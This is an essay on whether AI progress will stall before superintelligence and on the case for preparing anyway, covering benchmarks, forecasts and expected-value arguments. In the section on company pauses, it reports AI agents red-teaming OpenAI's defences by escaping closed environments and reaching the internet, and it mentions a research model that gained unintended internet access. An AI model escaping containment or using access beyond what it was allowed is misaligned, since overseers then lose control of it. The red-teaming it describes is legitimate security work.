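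Progress on Chollet's ARC-AGI-3 puzzles was even faster. The best score rose from about 0.5% in March 2026 to 30% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC Prize Foundation's standard set-up, which treats every company's model alike. The same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software for managing what the model keeps in view as it plays. The standard set-up is the right one for comparing models, but the 99.9% score is closer to what a customer could get. It also suggests that part of a model's apparent limit can come from the software around it.

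### Research mathematics

Mathematics has the advantage that a computer or other mathematicians can check the results, as happened with the two proofs mentioned earlier. In October 2026 OpenAI also published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

A Lean check establishes whether a proof is correct, but not whether the formal statement captures the question mathematicians were asking, whether the result is new, or how much of the work people did. Gebru and Bender (2026), in *「超知能」近づく？*, argue that when experts looked closely, the mathematical results AI companies announced over the summer were less original than they had seemed. That essay appeared in September, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Their argument is a good reason to wait for specialists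 to examine a result before believing a press release, but the verified proofs are hard to reconcile with any claim that AI mathematics had stalled.

### Forecasters' errors in both directions

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and AI experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The institute concluded in 2026 that the median expert on its current panel is also substantially underestimating progress.

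*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, erred in the other direction, by predicting some advances too early. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. According to the discussion under tdo's post, the scenario had a model scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the best actual score was 75%. Its steepest curve put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of that year, but GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August. One reader did not see how any model could reach four hours in time, and none did. Naam's chart shows Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, so on this measure the scenario was a few months early.

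Naam's own figure, that *AI 2027* overestimated by more than a hundred times, comes from comparing its curve with real work at AI companies. *AI 2027* had based the curve on tasks like METR's and had said that real work might be quite different. Naam is right that readers should not treat the curve as a forecast of what AI can do in an office.

Sceptical forecasts about the pace of progress have not done well either. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the doubling time would return to about seven months during 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer expand reinforcement learning so cheaply. Epoch AI's index showed no slowdown in the first nine months of 2026, but the prediction also covers 2027.

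In the months after GPT-4 came out, the median forecast among users of the forecasting site Metaculus was that "weakly general AI" would arrive around 2026. By July 2026, the median was August 2028. The earlier forecast was too optimistic, by at least two years if the later one is right. The table compares the Metaculus forecasts with others.

| Who | What they forecast | Median or central date | Condition |
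|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | None |
| Todd | "Something like AGI" | 2029 to 2030 | Recent trends continue |
| Metaculus users | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | None |
| Superforecasters | AGI | 2047 | It arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI | 2050 | It arrives before 2100 |

The 22-year gap between the first and last rows is partly due to different definitions. For weakly general AI, a single system has to pass a text-only Turing test, do well on a language puzzle and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game. Existing models could probably meet several of these conditions already, so the date depends partly on when somebody arranges the tests. The "first general AI system" must also assemble a model car, which takes a capable robot. The institute's panel had in mind a much higher standard,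 AI that outperforms a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It gave an 80% chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

Forecasts like these are hard to refute early. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10% chance of AI that could do the work of most professions by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. Such AI had not arrived by 2022, but their estimates implied a 90% chance of that outcome.

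### How long a stall would take to notice

If AI progress had stopped this autumn, the data would not show it for some time. Suppose every new model from now on had a time horizon of 12 hours, with an interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6. A trend that doubles every four months would take ten months to climb from 12 hours to 66, the top of that interval, and the measurements would not clearly contradict it until then. A trend that doubles every seven months would take 17 months. Longer tasks would narrow the interval, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure new models late or skip some.

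A reader of *METR Time Horizons* observed that the 80% figures seem to stagnate after GPT-4, until reinforcement learning brought a rapid rise. The data would have supported someone who announced a stall in early 2024, so another flat year would not be enough to establish a lasting stall.

Companies also hold models back. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that when METR examined Anthropic's research in the autumn, the company had three internal models that were better than anything it had released. From outside, a delay for safety reasons would look the same as a failure to improve.

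Convincing evidence of a stall would therefore require the best scores from all the leading companies to stay level for well over a year, on tests that still had plenty of unsolved problems, while the companies kept increasing their compute. Both new and old kinds of training would have to fail. Nothing like this had happened by late 2026. The closest example is the weak growth in dependable work at OpenAI, but it covers only one company and a few months.

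### Why fast progress does not rule out a ceiling

None of this shows that progress will continue, because an S-curve of the kind Modis describes looks exponential at first. If y is the current level and K is the ceiling, the standard S-curve lies below the pure exponential by the fraction y/K. Suppose the ceiling for time horizons is 1,000 hours, about half a working year. At 12 hours, the S-curve would be only 1.2% below the exponential, too little to detect. With measurements that can be off by a factor of two, the difference would become visible only at about 500 hours, one doubling short of the ceiling.

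Passenger aircraft are a real example of a stall. Their cruising speed roughly tripled between the mid-1930s and the first big jets of the late 1950s, but airliners today fly no faster than those jets, mainly because flying near the speed of sound uses so much fuel. An engineer who extrapolated the earlier trend in 1960 would have wrongly expected supersonic travel for everyone by the 1980s.

The failed predictions since 2022 that AI progress would stall should make people trust the next one less, especially if it rests on problems with a single method. But the measurements rule out only limits below the level AI has already reached, so there could still be a limit well above it.

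## Whether an expected stall is a reason not to prepare

Someone who has studied the evidence on AI progress may still think it will probably stop before superintelligence. Concluding that there is no need to prepare takes a separate argument, because people often prepare for things they don't expect, as they do when they buy fire insurance. Stuart Russell illustrates the leap from one to the other with a bus driver who keeps accelerating toward a cliff because he expects to run out of fuel first. Preparation for superintelligence could include research on controlling AI, outside testing, tighter security and, at the extreme, slowing development. The dangers of existing systems already justify some of these measures, but the stall view is mainly about dangers that only superintelligence would bring.

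### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He accepted that people might one day settle and overcrowd Mars, but nobody had set foot there yet, so he saw no way to work on the problem productively.

Russell replies that when to start preparing depends on how long preparation takes, as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, governments would not wait until 2068 to start working on a way to stop it, because nobody could say in advance how long that would take. He adds that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are already spending huge sums on more capable AI. He thinks a better comparison would be a plan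 to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 as their median date for AGI, if it arrives this century. If preparation takes 15 years, it has to begin by 2035 to have a one-in-two chance of finishing in time. If it takes 30 years, it should have begun by 2020.

Russell's asteroid example is a better answer to the claim that superintelligence will come later than to the claim that it will probably never come, because the astronomers in his example know that the asteroid will hit. A closer parallel to the second claim is 2024 YR4, a real asteroid. In February 2025, astronomers estimated that it had about a 3% chance of striking Earth in 2032. Although it would probably miss, they kept measuring its orbit, and within about a week the chance had fallen almost to zero.

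Ng's point about productive work is harder to answer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts a similar point about the recent past. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying them to learn about dangerous AI to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. But he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that even one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk.

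If he is right, Ng's argument was reasonable in 2015 but no longer holds. Even then it was probably too strong. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) mentions that he was already working on AI's risks in 2016, and Russell noticed the problem with fixed objectives without needing an advanced model.

### The arithmetic of a probable stall

Let q be the probability that progress stalls before superintelligence, c the chance of a catastrophe if it doesn't, and h the share of that danger that preparation removes. Preparation then lowers the total risk by

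(1 − q) · c · h.

Say that c is 20% and h is one half. With a 90% chance of a stall, the risk of catastrophe is 10% of 20%, or 2%. Preparation cuts that risk by one percentage point, to 1%. The last column of the table assumes that the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive.

| Chance of a stall | Risk without preparation | Risk with preparation | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
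| 90% | 2% | 1% | 80 million |
| 99% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8 million |
| 99.9999% | 0.00002% | 0.00001% | 800 |

The first two rows show dangers of 2% and 0.2%. People routinely pay to reduce risks of that size when the loss would be severe, so being 90% or even 99% sure of a stall is not enough by itself to dismiss preparation.

The value of c is a guess. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. The article criticises the media for hardly examining where such claims come from, and says the AI industry has set the terms of the debate. The complaint is fair, since nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. But sceptics can use their own number. If c is 2% instead of 20% and the chance of a stall is 90%, preparation still reduces the risk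 by 0.1 percentage points.

The value of h matters just as much. If Ng were right that nobody can do useful work on the problem, h would be close to zero, and preparation would be pointless no matter how likely superintelligence was.

### How sure a sceptic can be

In his November 2026 essay, the philosopher Dan Williams describes a position he calls "responsible AI scepticism". Such a sceptic accepts that AI is improving quickly, doesn't predict that deep learning is about to hit a wall, and doesn't think human abilities depend on anything a machine couldn't in principle reproduce. But the sceptic doubts that AI will soon automate its own research, quickly become superintelligent and then transform the world within a few years.

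Williams broadly shares these doubts. One of his reasons is that extraordinary events are rare, so a prediction of the fastest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence. However, he says that he knows of no conclusive sceptical argument, so sceptics have to allow that their opponents may be right, and that this possibility should "weigh heavily" on collective decisions. He also thinks the best sceptical arguments concern only how fast and how far AI will go, not the direction of change.

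His starting assumption is sensible for a claim about the next few years, but it gives much less support to the claim that superintelligent AI will never be built. A later arrival would also leave more time for preparations to succeed, which is a reason to start them.

Williams cites a confident forecast that turned out wrong. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the year it succeeded. One such miss proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. But the forecasters had good records, and very few people who expect a stall have a record that would justify 99% confidence, let alone 99.9999%.

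### When the probabilities become tiny

In the last row of the table, preparation lowers the risk by one in ten million. That still prevents 800 expected deaths, and counting future generations can make the figure far larger. Here the case for preparing depends on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss, and there are good objections to doing that.

Nick Bostrom's 2009 story "Pascal's Mugging" illustrates a problem with relying on expected value. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly false, so the mugger names a reward so large that, even multiplied by Pascal's tiny probability, it is worth more than the wallet. Someone who always follows expected value would have to hand over the wallet, and anyone willing to make big enough promises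 could rob him.

Nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably, either. If the chance that progress continues were one in a billion rather than one in a million, the expected deaths would fall from 800 to fewer than one, and no evidence about AI could show which probability is correct.

Precautions can also have a tiny chance of doing great harm. Suppose slowing AI down had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a discovery that would have saved humanity from a pandemic. That risk would make the slowdown ten times more harmful than helpful in the last row, but would hardly matter in the first.

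The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring any chance below one in 10,000, because a healthy man of 56 ignores the similar chance that he will die within a day. Any such cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and many small risks can add up to a large one. If the chance of catastrophe without a stall is 20%, Buffon's rule would let a person ignore the danger only if she were more than 99.95% sure of a stall.

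It is very hard to be almost certain of a stall, because the argument for one might contain a mistake. Toby Ord and two colleagues made this point about small risks in general in 2010. Suppose an argument implies that superintelligence has a one in a million chance of arriving, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the chance of superintelligence is 10%. The overall chance is then at least one in 10,000, a hundred times what the argument implied, and most of it comes from the possible error. This is a practical worry because the attempted proofs that AGI is impossible had serious gaps.

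The objections to tiny probabilities are therefore sound, but very few sceptics can rely on them, because most people who expect a stall have the levels of confidence shown in the table's first two rows.

### What it costs to prepare for something that never comes

Preparation would be less worthwhile if it had serious downsides, and the main downside critics mention is losing AI's benefits. The Persuasion article on superintelligence argues that hampering AI might deprive people of the tools they need against asteroids, climate change and famine.

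Suppose that AI will eventually prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, and that preparation delays this by a year. The delay would cost six million lives. By the table's figures, it would be well worth it at 90% confidence in a stall, since preparation would prevent 80 million expected deaths. At 99% it would be only slightly worthwhile, and beyond about 99.25% it would do more harm than good. (The figures for AI's benefits are invented.)

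People who expect AI to stall have weak grounds for objecting that preparation would delay cures. If AI stops improving soon, it will not produce most of those cures. Much preparation also causes no delay, since a company can pay for outside tests or better security while its research continues.

Preparing for superintelligence also uses attention that could go to other problems. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* says that extravagant worst cases obscure more immediate risks. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* favours questions about who approves AI systems, who checks their output and who answers for their failures. Researchers on the two sides of this argument have often been hostile to each other. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls a talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson,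 who had once thought the two terms meant much the same and then learned that the two communities "despise each other".

There is some evidence that the public can worry about both existential threats from AI and its present harms. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential threats made people more concerned about them, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Governments, however, have to divide a fixed budget and limited legislative time between the two. The trade-off is smallest for measures that serve both purposes, such as independent testing and a duty to report serious incidents.

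Concentrated power seems the most serious of the three costs. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who objects to Amodei's proposed law. He says that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could shut it down, and that established companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would apply only to the leading developers and leave them liable for harm they cause. That would spare small companies, but it would not stop a government from misusing its power to block a rival's model. The agency might well remain even if superintelligence never came.

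The Year 2000 computer problem shows how hard it is to judge such costs afterwards. Many older programs stored years as two digits and could have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Estimates of worldwide spending on repairs usually start at about $300 billion, and very little went wrong. Programmers took this as proof that the work had succeeded, while critics pointed out that some countries that spent much less also had few problems. ITWeb cites the case to warn against apocalyptic language, but also says the repairs took substantial work.

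### Stops that people choose

AI progress could stall because people choose to stop it, not only because AI companies run into a problem such as a shortage of chips. In his 2010 paper "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", the philosopher David Chalmers argued that machines far more intelligent than people would arrive unless what he called a defeater stopped them. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a disaster or a lack of resources. Others are motivational, meaning that people lose interest in building such machines or actively prevent it.

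Either a physical limit or a decision to stop could prevent superintelligent AI from ever being built, but they have different implications for what to do. A physical limit will hold whether or not anybody believes in it, while a decision to stop lasts only until somebody reverses it and depends on people thinking the danger is serious enough to justify stopping.

Several companies made such decisions in 2026. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, when a faulty setting gave a research model limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October without internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents escaped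 from closed environments, moved between systems and reached the internet, and OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses they found.

Singal reported that week in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI had also announced that, because of safety concerns, it would not release its latest model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision held back one model but did not end the series.

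In September, Amodei urged the industry to slow down because AI was speeding up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and that Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

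These stops are short. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, a full six-week delay would leave the horizon about a fifth shorter than it would otherwise have been, and an 11-day pause would leave it about 6% shorter. Outsiders also have trouble checking the stops. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that new products kept appearing. But the article accepts that there was some real delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

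Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next ones, except for safety work. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait. Its last two Mythos models came out about ten weeks apart, so the longer wait could keep one model from helping to build the next.

Amodei still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it, or explain why he believes that AI can be built safely. Both are reasonable questions, since the concern about authoritarian states is only an objection to a pause they don't join.

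Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded the same day by instead suggesting flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. People would choose such a limit, but it would be above the human level.

### The refusals

President Trump rejected the September call within two days. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports his view that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT". Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) explains that Trump sees AI as a contest with China, and that he and his allies consider the warnings overblown or self-serving. A divided Congress had not acted.

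His position has not changed much since. At the end of September, six AI companies signed a voluntary one-page agreement with the White House on safety reviews and outside audits, which the president described as "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). In November he declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" (RadarOnline, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*, 2026), although he uses the term for AI in general. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

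Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence after Meta's AI chief warned in November that superintelligence was arriving.

Unlike Russell's bus driver, Trump does not defend his refusal by predicting that AI will run out of fuel. Expecting AI to stall also does not commit anyone to continuing its development. The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic are unable to create superintelligence, but in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* he considers the attempt dangerous in itself.

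### Relying on the brakes

Some people who expect a stall may be counting on pauses, laws or a public backlash to cause it. They cannot then use the expected stall as a reason to oppose those measures, because their prediction assumes that the measures will happen.

A forecaster deciding whether to act needs the probability that AI will stall if nobody acts, which can be much lower than her overall probability of a stall. Suppose she gives a 40% chance to a natural obstacle stopping AI, such as a shortage of power, and a further 50% to governments or companies stepping in. She is then 90% sure that superintelligence won't be built. If it would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, she puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 2%. But if she persuades everyone that no one needs to step in, only the 40% remains. The chance of superintelligence rises to 60% and the risk of catastrophe to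 12%, six times her original figure.

Parents who skip a measles vaccination because measles is rare are relying on other people's choices. Measles is rare mainly because other parents vaccinate, and it returns where enough of them stop. An AI company that keeps going at full speed because it expects Congress or its competitors to slow AI down is relying on others in the same way. At the end of November 2026, Amodei was still only outlining what Congress might put in a law to slow AI down.
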